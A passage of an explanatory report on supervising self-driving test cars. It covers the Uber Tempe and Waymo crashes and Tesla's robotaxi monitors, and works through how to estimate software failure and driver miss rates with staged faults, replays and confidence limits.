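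Uber still had the recordings from the inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed them, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The true number of violators was probably higher because supervisors checked so few recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Her file contained no reprimands, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

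Those 18 cases were a warning that some drivers would use their phones, but Uber had no second person, real-time attention alert or independent emergency braking in the car as a backup if the driver did.

### The dispute over responsibility

The argument for blaming Vasquez is straightforward. Her job was to watch the road, she knew that phones were forbidden, and she set up the video before the drive began. Her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB found no sign that fatigue or drugs had impaired her, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash.

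The case against Uber is that its safeguard depended on one person's constant attention, and the company did little to ensure that attention. The NTSB listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its drivers, and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

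Much of the dispute is about whether the phone use was a personal choice or a predictable result of the work. The NTSB treated it as both, calling the longest glance deliberate but prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". These findings are compatible, because a driver can be at fault for something that her employer should have expected and prevented. Complacency doesn't fully explain the phone use, since Vasquez put the phone in place before the software had driven a mile that evening, but months of uneventful drives may have taught her that she could get away with it.

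Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Shepardson (2023) reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, a court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

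The plea ended the case without a trial, so no jury decided how to divide the blame between the driver and the company. The NTSB did not either, because its job is to prevent accidents and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

The law journal article questions whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. That is a fair objection to relying on drivers for sudden failures, but it applies poorly to this crash, because an attentive driver would have had at least two seconds to respond. The article also classifies the car as Level 3, in which a user may look away until the car asks for help, but Uber's instructions did not allow this. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as the NTSB's chairman, gave a broader reason for such confusion. Federal authorities regulate vehicles and the states regulate drivers,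 but in a test car it may not be obvious whether the vehicle or the driver is in control.

### A takeover that injured a motorcyclist

Seven months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, was watching the road and responded quickly to a hazard, but his response caused a collision.

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes. A car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a truck. The test driver took over and steered into the right-hand lane, which a motorcyclist travelling at 28 mph had just entered to overtake. The motorcycle and the Waymo car's rear right corner collided, and an ambulance took the injured rider to hospital. These details come from Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), which it filed with the state.

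In that filing, Waymo wrote that the driver had taken over "out of an abundance of caution". In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive instead wrote that the driver had reacted in a split second to what he thought would be a collision. The driver had not seen the motorcyclist. The chief executive added that the software had been tracking both vehicles and that, in a simulation, it slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided everyone. This is plausible, but Waymo ran the simulation and had an interest in the result.

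In a similar case before the Tempe crash, an Uber test driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. The driver steered away from it and hit a parked car.

Drivers who are advised to take over at the first doubt should therefore also be trained to brake by default and to swerve only when they know the next lane is clear. Braking can still lead to a collision from behind, as in the earlier Mountain View case of the car that did not stop for a pedestrian. But braking within the lane is usually less dangerous than changing lanes without checking the mirrors, because a driver who has been watching the road ahead knows more about the space in front of the car than about the lane beside it.

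### A test driver asleep

In June 2018 a lone Waymo test driver fell asleep on a motorway near the company's office in Mountain View, after about an hour on the road. Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* summarises the account, which two people gave to the technology site The Information. The driver accidentally touched the accelerator, which switched the software off. A bell signalled that the car was in manual mode, and a second alert followed, but he did not wake up. The car then hit the central barrier. He was unhurt, and no other vehicle was involved.

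The software had been driving without reported trouble until the sleeping driver lightly touched the accelerator. The car crashed because its controls treated that touch as a decision to drive and gave him control. It used only sound to alert him that he was in charge, which works only if the driver is awake. A safer design would keep steering after a touch on the accelerator until it detected hands on the wheel, and would slow to a stop if nobody responded.

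Waymo responded by putting two drivers in the car on night shifts. It had previously cut its crews from two to one, as Uber had.

### Tesla's robotaxis and their safety monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, using Model Y cars with an employee on board that it calls a safety monitor. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla at first had the descriptions of its crashes redacted as confidential but released them in May 2026.

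Tesla's robotaxis had been in nine crashes by November 2025 and 14 by January 2026, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. EVwire lists 17 crashes up to March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 mph. By July, Tesla had filed 22 crash reports, including its first from Dallas and Houston, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Electrek, which had long criticised Tesla's secrecy, concluded from the released descriptions that other drivers had caused most of the crashes by rear-ending or sideswiping the robotaxis.

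The monitor's seat matters because someone in the passenger seat cannot reach the pedals and can hardly steer. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, says the fleet's monitors sit in the front passenger seat. But O'Kane (2026), in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, says the monitor was behind the wheel in both of the crashes he describes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* repeats this from O'Kane's article, so it is not independent confirmation. Jacobs and O'Kane can both be right if Tesla used different seats on different trips.

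| Crash | What happened | Where the monitor sat |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A remote operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph | Behind the wheel, according to O'Kane |
| September 2025, Austin | The car hit a metal chain at 6 mph while turning into a car park | Front passenger seat, if Jacobs' general description applies |
| September 2025, Austin | The car hit an animal at 27 mph | Front passenger seat, on the same assumption |
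| January 2026, Austin | A remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph | Behind the wheel, according to O'Kane |
| March 2026, Austin | Another car ran into the stationary robotaxi from behind | In the car; Tesla's description gives no seat |
| May 2026, Houston | A remote operator drove into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph | Unclear; Tesla listed only a remote operator |

Before the fence and barricade crashes, the monitor had asked for help, once because the software would not move the car and once with navigation. A remote operator then took over the driving. This adds a third party to an arrangement in which it must already be clear whether the driver or the software is in charge. A monitor who has just handed over the problem may assume that the remote operator can see the fence. A car travelling at 8 mph can stop in about a metre, so a monitor with a foot over the brake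 could have prevented either crash until almost the last moment. A programme that allows remote driving should tell the monitor to keep supervising and make sure that the monitor's brake pedal overrides the remote commands.

Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek notes, because the reports cover only collisions. Tesla does not publish how often remote operators drive without incident. Waymo avoids the risk of remote driving by having its remote staff advise the software instead. It told a US senator in February 2026 that it had an exception for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, which it had used only in training.

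Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin in the autumn of 2026, and it had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened on driverless trips at no more than about 5 mph, according to Webtekno's Turkish news report *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two that caused injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver on board. Tesla used test drivers at the speeds where a crash does more harm, so these injuries don't show that the drivers made the car more dangerous.

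In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) claims that the federal data available in late November show robotaxi crashes rising faster than mileage. Motorhead also counts five interventions by remote operators.

### Why crashes per mile mislead

Jacobs estimates that the robotaxis crashed once every 55,000 miles, based on nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles up to November 2025. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, or one every 200,000 miles when adjusted for unreported crashes. The robotaxis therefore appear to crash about four to nine times as often as human drivers, even with a monitor on board.

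The robotaxi and human crash rates cover different kinds of crashes. Companies have to tell NHTSA about bumps that few people would report to the police, such as touching a chain at 6 mph. If police would have recorded only three of the nine crashes, the robotaxi rate would be one every 167,000 miles, which is three times the police-reported human rate instead of nine times. The adjusted human figure narrows this difference, but nobody knows whether it includes equally minor contacts. The robotaxis also drove only in Austin, while the human figures cover the whole country, including motorways with few junctions. Both counts include crashes in which someone else was at fault.

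Bad luck alone would not explain the gap, because with nine crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash every 29,000 miles to one every 120,000. A fair comparison would still need crashes of the same severity on similar roads.

Even then, the rate would reflect the combined performance of the test driver and the software. Suppose the software in one fleet fails dangerously every 1,000 miles and its drivers miss one failure in 100. In another, the software fails dangerously every 50,000 miles and the drivers miss half the failures. If every missed failure causes a crash, both fleets crash once every 100,000 miles, even though the first has much better drivers and the second has much better software. This difference does not show up in crash data, which leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent.

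Crash counts can also miss some supervision failures. Waymo ticked the box for conventional driving in its report on the motorcyclist, because the test driver had already taken over. The software was also off when the sleeping driver's car hit the barrier. In Tempe, Vasquez's steering switched the software off 0.02 seconds before the impact. A programme that counts only crashes with the software on at impact would miss all three. It should also count any crash that happens shortly after the software switches off.

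### Sorting the cases by what failed

These crashes call for different remedies, so it helps to sort them by what first went wrong in the supervision. In a *detection* failure, the driver does not notice the problem. In a *timing* failure, the driver notices but acts too late. In a *choice of action* failure, the driver acts in time but does the wrong thing. In a *controls* failure, the car or the rules about who controls it prevent effective supervision. An *organisation* failure is a company decision that makes the other failures more likely.

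| Case | First failure | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Detection: the driver was looking at her phone | Controls: delayed braking without an alert, emergency braking off. Organisation: one driver, little review of video |
| Uber, parked car | Choice of action: the driver steered away from one vehicle into another | Unknown |
| Waymo, motorcyclist | Choice of action: the driver changed lanes | Detection: he had not seen the motorcyclist |
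| Waymo, sleeping driver | Detection: the driver was asleep | Controls: a touch on the pedal switched the software off. Organisation: one driver |
| Tesla, fence and barricade | Controls: a remote operator drove while the monitor was in the car | Choice of action by the remote operator |
| Tesla, chain in Austin | Detection or timing | Possibly controls, if the monitor could not reach the brake |
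| Tesla, hit from behind while stationary | No sign of a supervision failure | |

None of these crashes is clearly a timing failure, although the Volvo experiments suggest that such failures are common when a driver trusts the software. This is probably because investigators can identify a timing failure only if they know when the driver first saw the hazard. In Tempe they could follow the driver's eyes on video, but they cannot tell from a short description of a crash whether a driver overlooked a chain or saw it and waited for the car to stop. Test programmes should therefore keep synchronised recordings of the driver's face, hands and feet for every crash, however minor.

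Organisational failures are probably undercounted as well. The NTSB found Uber's after a fatal crash, by spending many months interviewing staff and examining training records, video checks and staffing decisions. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of the low-speed Tesla crashes, so the lack of organisational causes in those rows is not evidence that there were none.

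## Measuring whether driver and software together are safe enough

To judge whether the driver and software together are safe enough, a test programme has to estimate how often the software fails dangerously and how often its drivers don't catch those failures. A crash report can explain how supervision broke down once, but it leaves out every failure that a test driver caught.

### Koopman and Osyk's safety case

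A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, outline one for road testing. A programme has to support three claims:

1. The test driver is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
2. The driver's response deals with the failure adequately.
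3. The software fails in a pattern that a person can supervise.

A driver can be alert and quick and still respond badly, like the Waymo driver who changed lanes into a motorcyclist's path. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) traces the order of events in reported crashes. Immediately after 51% of the disengagements, another road user hit the test car. After 10%, the test car hit another vehicle, and after 7% it hit an object. Every case in the sample ended in a crash, so these figures do not measure how often takeovers go wrong in general. Still, they show that a programme should count a takeover as a success only after following the car until it is stable.

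*Supervisability* is how well a person can detect and correct a given system's failures. It depends on the pattern of those failures, which Koopman and Osyk want to suit the driver. This is a different goal from making failures as rare as possible. Software that drifts slowly out of its lane once a day may be easier to supervise than software that swerves without warning once a month.

### The risk as a product

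Suppose the software fails dangerously *f* times per mile, and the driver fails to prevent harm in a share *m* of those failures. This share is the *miss probability*. Over *N* miles the software fails *f* × *N* times on average, and the driver misses *f* × *N* × *m* of those failures. Dividing by *N* gives the rate per mile:

unprevented dangerous failures per mile = dangerous failures per mile × miss probability

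According to Koopman and Osyk, the total rate of observed failures *includes* this product. Other harm adds to this, such as a crash the driver causes by taking over needlessly. A failure that the driver doesn't prevent also doesn't always end in a crash, because the road may be empty.

If the software fails dangerously once every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one failure in 1,000, one dangerous failure goes uncorrected every million miles. If a new version fails only once every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to smooth driving and misses one failure in 50, one goes uncorrected every 500,000 miles. The test is then twice as dangerous, even though the software fails a tenth as often. To keep the risk the same, the driver could miss no more than one failure in 100.

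Whether a given rate is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* proposes that a test car should endanger the public no more than an ordinary person delivering pizza does. The essay puts ordinary driving at roughly one injury crash every 2 million miles and one death every 80 million. It also cites reports that Uber's cars needed real help from the driver every 13 miles and Waymo's every 80,000. If each of those occasions would otherwise have injured someone, matching the injury rate of ordinary driving would require Uber's drivers to miss no more than one in about 154,000, and Waymo's no more than one in 25. Most of the occasions were surely less serious, so the true requirements were looser, but a miss rate that is low enough for one fleet can still be far too high for another.

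The pizza standard is also lenient, because the average for ordinary driving includes drunk, exhausted and newly licensed drivers. A company that screens and trains its drivers should aim to do better.

### The middle region, where supervision is weakest

Koopman and Osyk divide the development of the software into five regions, according to how often it fails dangerously.

| Dangerous failures | Effect on the driver | Main concern |
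|---|---|---|
| Every few seconds | The driver fights the car constantly | The software does not belong on public roads yet |
| Fairly often | The driver stays alert, because another failure may come within minutes | Choosing and carrying out the right response, and eventual fatigue |
| Infrequent | The driver loses focus and responds late or wrongly | Failures are still common enough to hurt people |
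| Very infrequent, and the software detects most of them | Even a rather disengaged driver may cope after an early warning | Whether the warning comes early enough |
| Almost never | The driver is there in case "never" turns out to be wrong | It is hard to know how to evaluate the driver |

They call the middle region the "valley of degraded supervision". Risk can rise there, as in the earlier example of middling software, but only up to a limit, because the driver's probability of missing a failure cannot exceed 1. A driver who at first misses one failure in 1,000 can become at most 1,000 times worse. Once the driver misses every failure, each improvement in the software lowers the risk by the same proportion.

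A company that relaxes supervision as its software improves is therefore relaxing it at the worst time. Koopman and Osyk argue that driver training and attention checks probably need to become stricter as software goes from immature to moderately mature, and that the company should revisit its safety case as the failure rate falls.

### Evidence for the curves

Koopman and Osyk illustrate the valley with two hypothetical curves, one for drivers who supervise well and one for drivers who supervise less well. Along part of the second curve, the test car is more dangerous than an ordinary car driven by a person.

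Laboratory research supports their general direction. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. But even then they did worse than people who did the task by hand, so a programme should not assume that drivers of immature software catch nearly every failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

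*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied people in a simulated Level 3 car who were allowed to do other things while it drove. They monitored the car more as soon as a failure began and less as soon as it ended. Their trust dropped after the failure and then recovered fully. If test drivers react similarly, each failure would make them more attentive only briefly, and long gaps between failures would leave them less watchful.

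*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes the findings on reliability and takeover performance in automated cars as inconclusive. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) reported in *Autonomous Vehicles* that California test drivers reacted more slowly with more automated miles. This fits the curves, but the records behind it leave out the failures that drivers missed.

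Drivers probably miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The evidence does not show that their performance declines fast enough to create a valley, where driver and software together become less safe even though the software has improved. Wrongly assuming that there is no valley would endanger other road users, so a programme should assume that there is one until it has measured its own drivers' performance.

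### When driver and software fail together

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* describes the errors of the car and the driver as "reasonably independent". It suggests that they might even offset each other, because drivers may pay more attention in the complicated traffic that gives the software trouble. That is plausible at a busy junction, but the car and the driver can also err at the same time, because low sun dazzles both cameras and eyes, and a parked van can hide a child from both.

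Suppose 90% of dangerous failures are easy for the driver, who misses one in 1,000 of them, and 10% are hard, with one miss in 10. The average miss probability is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about one in 92

The hard failures are a tenth of the total but account for 92% of the misses. If training eliminated every miss among the easy failures, the average miss rate would improve only to one in 100. Halving the misses among the hard failures would improve it to about one in 170. A programme that tested its drivers only on easy failures would report a miss rate of one in 1,000, which would understate the overall rate by a factor of 11.

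Multiplying two averages can also hide the problem. In another invented case, a fleet drives 90% of its miles in daylight and 10% at dusk:

| Conditions | Dangerous failures | Driver misses | Unprevented failures while driving in these conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | One every 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | One every 10 million miles |
| Dusk | One every 1,000 miles | 1 in 100 | One every 100,000 miles |

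If the company averages the failure rate and the miss probability over all its miles and multiplies the two averages, it gets one unprevented failure every 2.8 million miles. Weighting the last column by mileage gives the correct figure of one every 920,000 miles, or three times as many failures. A programme should therefore multiply the two separately for each kind of road, light and weather, and only then combine the results.

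### Staged faults and the rule of three

The most direct way to measure miss probability is to make the car misbehave on a closed track and count how often the driver fails to correct it. If the true miss probability is *p*, a driver catches *n* faults in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit, the programme needs to test enough faults that a driver at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all. Setting *p* to the limit and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

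| Claim about the miss probability | Faults needed if drivers miss none | Faults needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

A company with 20 drivers that staged one fault per driver per working day would need 150 days to stage 3,000 faults. Staging ten per driver per day would be faster, but the company would then be measuring drivers who expect a fault every hour, while its real software may fail once a month.

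The result also describes the group and may not hold for each driver. If one of the 20 missed one fault in 50 and the others missed none, the group average would be one in 1,000. That driver would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 150 faults they faced.

Few companies are likely to stage 3,000 realistic faults. A company that stages 300, and whose drivers miss none of them, has evidence that the probability of a miss is below one in 100. It should use one in 100 in its risk calculation, even if it believes its drivers are better than that.

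### How closely staged faults resemble real ones

Staged faults tend to make drivers look better than they are. The simulator experiment by George and colleagues included a silent failure in every drive. This design suited a comparison of two kinds of steering control, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often drivers miss a failure that comes after weeks without one.

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* explains that estimating drivers' responses reliably requires repeating a failure, but if only a few kinds are repeated, participants become practised and can predict them. The researchers therefore varied how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. They fitted a statistical model to the steering responses and used it to simulate the outcomes of hypothetical failures. A test programme could do the same with lane drifts, though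 a model of how people correct a drift cannot predict whether they will notice a pedestrian the software has missed.

A programme can make staged faults more realistic by copying failures from its own logs, in the same proportions as on the road. As in training, some sessions should contain no fault, and some faults should come near the end of a shift. Drivers on a closed track will still expect a fault, and the tests can't include kinds of fault that nobody has thought of, which may be the hardest for a driver to recognise. Programmes should therefore treat the miss probability on the track as a lower limit for the one on the road.

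### Simulators and attention records

A simulator can present thousands of faults, including ones too dangerous to test on a track. But drivers know that nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so simulators are more useful for comparisons than for absolute figures. If drivers in a simulator miss twice as many faults in the fourth hour as in the first, and fresh drivers on the track miss one in 100, the programme might plan for one in 50 late in a shift.

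Records of where drivers look come from real shifts, without staged faults, and can disprove optimistic claims about how rarely drivers miss failures. If a driver spends 1% of the time in glances away from the road that are too long to leave time for a response, and failures come at random moments, the driver will miss about 1% of them, so a claimed miss probability of one in 1,000 could not be true. Drivers who choose quiet moments to look away will do somewhat better than this. But drivers also miss failures while looking at the road, so good records do not prove good supervision.

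In Sydney, Gerling Konrad and colleagues observed that people acting as safety drivers gradually paid less attention to their surroundings as they grew used to the technology. The study included only seven people, so it was too small to show how large this effect would be in a fleet. A company can look for the same trend by comparing each driver's records from week to week.

### Replaying interventions

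A takeover shows that the driver was worried, but the car might have handled the situation without help. Tesla owners quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) could not always tell whether the car would have crashed if they had not taken over. A safe outcome after a takeover does not show whether the takeover was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) makes the same point about software that monitors a car's planned manoeuvres. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to determine whether it was necessary.

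Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo does this for its test drivers:

1. Engineers give the software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. They use the version that was running in the car at the time.
2. A simulation calculates how the software would have driven for the next few seconds.
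3. The engineers check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.
4. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and check again.

The last step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who is waiting on the pavement, but the test driver takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to brake. In a replay without the test driver's input, the recorded car behind would hit the slower test car, although its real driver would probably have slowed down.

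In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers in the Phoenix area. Schwall and colleagues combined these with 65,000 driverless miles and counted 20 actual contacts, mostly vehicles hitting the Waymo car from behind. In another 27 cases, the replay predicted a contact that the driver had prevented. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in the replay. Waymo counted every end of automated driving as a disengagement, so many of these were probably routine.

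Drivers prevented 27 predicted contacts, about one every 226,000 miles. Even if they missed none, this shows only that their probability of missing one was below about one in 10, with 95% confidence. A year of driving by a large fleet therefore provides less evidence about the drivers than 30 staged faults would, although the failures on the road were real.

The replay's results also depend on assumptions about how other drivers would react. In one case, a vehicle came the wrong way down the road at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not react. A different assumption could have turned the collision into a near miss. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders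 cannot easily check them.

A company that replays only takeovers will also overlook failures that nobody noticed. It should search the rest of its recordings for close passes and late braking where the driver did not intervene. Each case falls into one of four groups: a necessary intervention, a needless one, a missed failure, or normal driving that the driver rightly left alone. Salako and Muhammad show that if their software monitor's errors are logged without recording whether they were false alarms or misses, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A test driver's log that records only "driver error" has the same problem.

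### Why disengagement rates mislead

Companies and journalists have often measured progress in miles per disengagement. Suppose the software fails dangerously ten times in 10,000 miles and an alert driver catches every failure. The company records one disengagement per 1,000 miles. A few months later, the software is no better, but the driver has become complacent and misses half the failures. The company now records one disengagement per 2,000 miles, so its software appears to have become twice as good.

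Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against treating the disengagement rate as a safety measure. Precautionary takeovers and unnoticed failures distort it, as they do the California reaction times, and a company may try to improve the rate instead of safety. Even after a long improving trend, the latest update may make the car less safe, and a forecast based on the trend cannot reflect this until the car starts to fail more often.

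Crashes are far rarer than disengagements. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a paper on an automated shuttle, cites an analysis by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California, or about 1,300 disengagements for every crash. Even a large change in the disengagement rate may therefore reflect little change in danger.

The records can still help plan road tests. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by the same research group, forecasts disengagements for this purpose. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) designs reliability tests from two years of Californian records, mainly Waymo's. Such tests can show that a fleet meets a target for disengagements, but not that it is safe, unless someone has separately established which disengagements mattered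 and how many failures the drivers missed.

### How many crash-free miles it would take

Counting crashes avoids these problems but takes too long. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). Kalra and Paddock reached this figure in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Waymo's Phoenix fleet would need 45 years to drive that far at its 2019 pace.

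Koopman (2018) recommends testing for three to ten times the expected distance between serious accidents. If one such accident is expected every 100 million miles, that means up to a billion miles of testing, which he compares to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that such calculations assume random, independent failures, but software may fail every time it meets a particular unusual situation. Testers could drive a billion miles without finding such a failure if the situation never came up.

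Zhao and colleagues asked whether evidence from before the road test, such as simulation and checks on an independent safety system, could reduce the mileage. Their Bayesian method starts from how confident an assessor already is that the car meets a strict goal. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. To be cautious, the method assumes that if the car misses the goal, it is only just worse than a human. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply them by 19/9, or 2.1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, because a less safe car would be a little more likely to have had one:

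miles needed = ln(19/9) ÷ (0.0000000109 − 0.000000000109) ≈ 69 million

An assessor who is only 10% sure at the outset needs 476 million miles of driving, more than in the RAND calculation. Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but only if it justifies the initial confidence. Being 90% sure that an unfinished car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong claim.

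Each software update requires more driving. If the old version has driven those 69 million miles, the new one needs another 19 million without a death if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no less safe, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure. Test fleets update their software much more often than these distances would allow.

Like a crash rate, a clean record with a test driver on board says little about how the software would do alone.

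### A reviewer's checklist

Estimating the two factors separately requires much less driving than waiting for crashes. Suppose a company finds 100 dangerous failures in 100,000 miles, including those that its drivers missed. The true rate is then at most one every 850 miles, with 95% confidence. If its drivers also catch 3,000 staged faults without a miss, multiplying the upper limits for the two factors gives at most one unprevented failure every 850,000 miles. Since either estimate could be wrong, the combined confidence is only about 90%. To show the same rate directly, the company would need about 2.5 million miles in which no dangerous failure got past a driver. With only 300 staged faults, the upper limit rises to one unprevented failure every 85,000 miles. The company would then lack good evidence that the programme is safe, though this would not prove it dangerous.

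A reviewer can use the following questions to check such a calculation.

| Question | Useful evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the software fail dangerously? | Counts for the current version, by road type, light and weather | The company offers only a disengagement rate |
| How often do drivers miss a failure? | Results of unannounced staged faults, some late in a shift, with the number of trials | A "zero misses" claim based on a few dozen faults |
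| Do drivers respond well? | Recordings that follow each takeover until the car is stable | The company counts every takeover as a success |
| Can a person supervise these failures? | A time budget for each kind of failure | The software can still swerve faster than anyone can react |
| Do driver and software fail in the same conditions? | A separate risk calculation for each condition | The company multiplies one overall average by another |
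| What did the interventions prevent? | Replays with the software version that was in the car, plus a search for failures nobody caught | Only the company has seen the simulation's assumptions |
| What happens when the software improves? | New measurements of miss probability after major updates | The company cuts crews or checks because disengagements have fallen |
| What do the miles prove? | Miles driven by the current version, with a stated confidence level | The company credits the software with miles that drivers supervised |
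| What would stop the tests? | A written limit on unprevented failures | No result would lead the company to stop |

A reviewer who can ask for only one item should ask for the results of tests in which the company introduced faults late in a shift without warning the driver. A company can compile most of the other evidence from logs it already keeps, but it has to set up these tests deliberately.

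## Deciding when the driver can leave the driver's seat

Companies usually move the test driver away from the controls in steps, to another seat, another vehicle or an office, until no car has a person assigned to watch only it. Each step reduces what the person can do, and most add a delay before they can act.

### What each step takes away

| Where the person is | What they can still do | Added delay | What they can no longer correct |
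|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer, brake, accelerate, signal | None | Failures that leave less time than a person needs |
| Front passenger seat, with a stop control | Stop the car, call for help | Little or none | Steering faults, and dangers that a stop makes worse |
| Following car | Order a stop by radio, help once the car has stopped | Radio delay and a poorer view | Most hazards in front of the test car, which blocks the view |
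| Remote desk, one person per car | Drive, stop or advise, depending on the equipment | Time for video to arrive and a command to return | Sudden failures, anything the cameras miss, and any fault that also cuts the connection |
| Remote team shared by the fleet | Answer requests, advise, stop a car | Seconds or longer, until someone takes the request | Silent failures |

The safeguard weakens most at the last step, when a shared team replaces a remote observer for each car. Someone at a desk who watches one car can still notice that it has not slowed for a red light. A shared team normally looks at a car only after the car requests help, so the team cannot catch a failure that the software has not detected.

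A following car is a weak safeguard for a moving test car. The person in it can see the test car drift out of its lane or notice a broken brake light, but can't see a child in front of the test car. If that person is also driving, they have to watch the traffic around their own car too. Following cars are more useful for rescuing a test car that has stopped.

Without a driver, small parts of the driving task can also go undone. According to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* (2026), the driverless lorries on a Texas motorway could not sound their horns by themselves.

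### Why a stop button cannot replace steering

Suppose a test car misreads the lane markings at roadworks and drives 1.5 metres too far to the left, partly in the oncoming lane. It is travelling at 30 mph, and another car is approaching at the same speed, 70 metres away. The person on board takes one second to respond. By then the cars are 43 metres apart, with 1.6 seconds left before they meet.

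With a steering wheel, the person can move the car 1.5 metres back to the right. If the car accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² and then straightens at the same rate, this takes 1.2 seconds, and the cars pass each other.

With a stop button, the test car brakes at 7 m/s² and stops after 1.9 seconds, still in the oncoming lane. The other car is then less than 5 metres away. Unless its driver has braked or swerved, it hits the stationary test car at 30 mph about a third of a second later, even though the monitor responded correctly and as quickly as before.

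A stop control works well when the danger is ahead and the car stops in a safe place. It does not help a car that is already in the wrong place, such as on a level crossing. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) mentions Waymo cars that drove onto train tracks. A remote stop has the same limit. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires remote staff to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path", wherever that is.

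### Remote staff and the delay they work with

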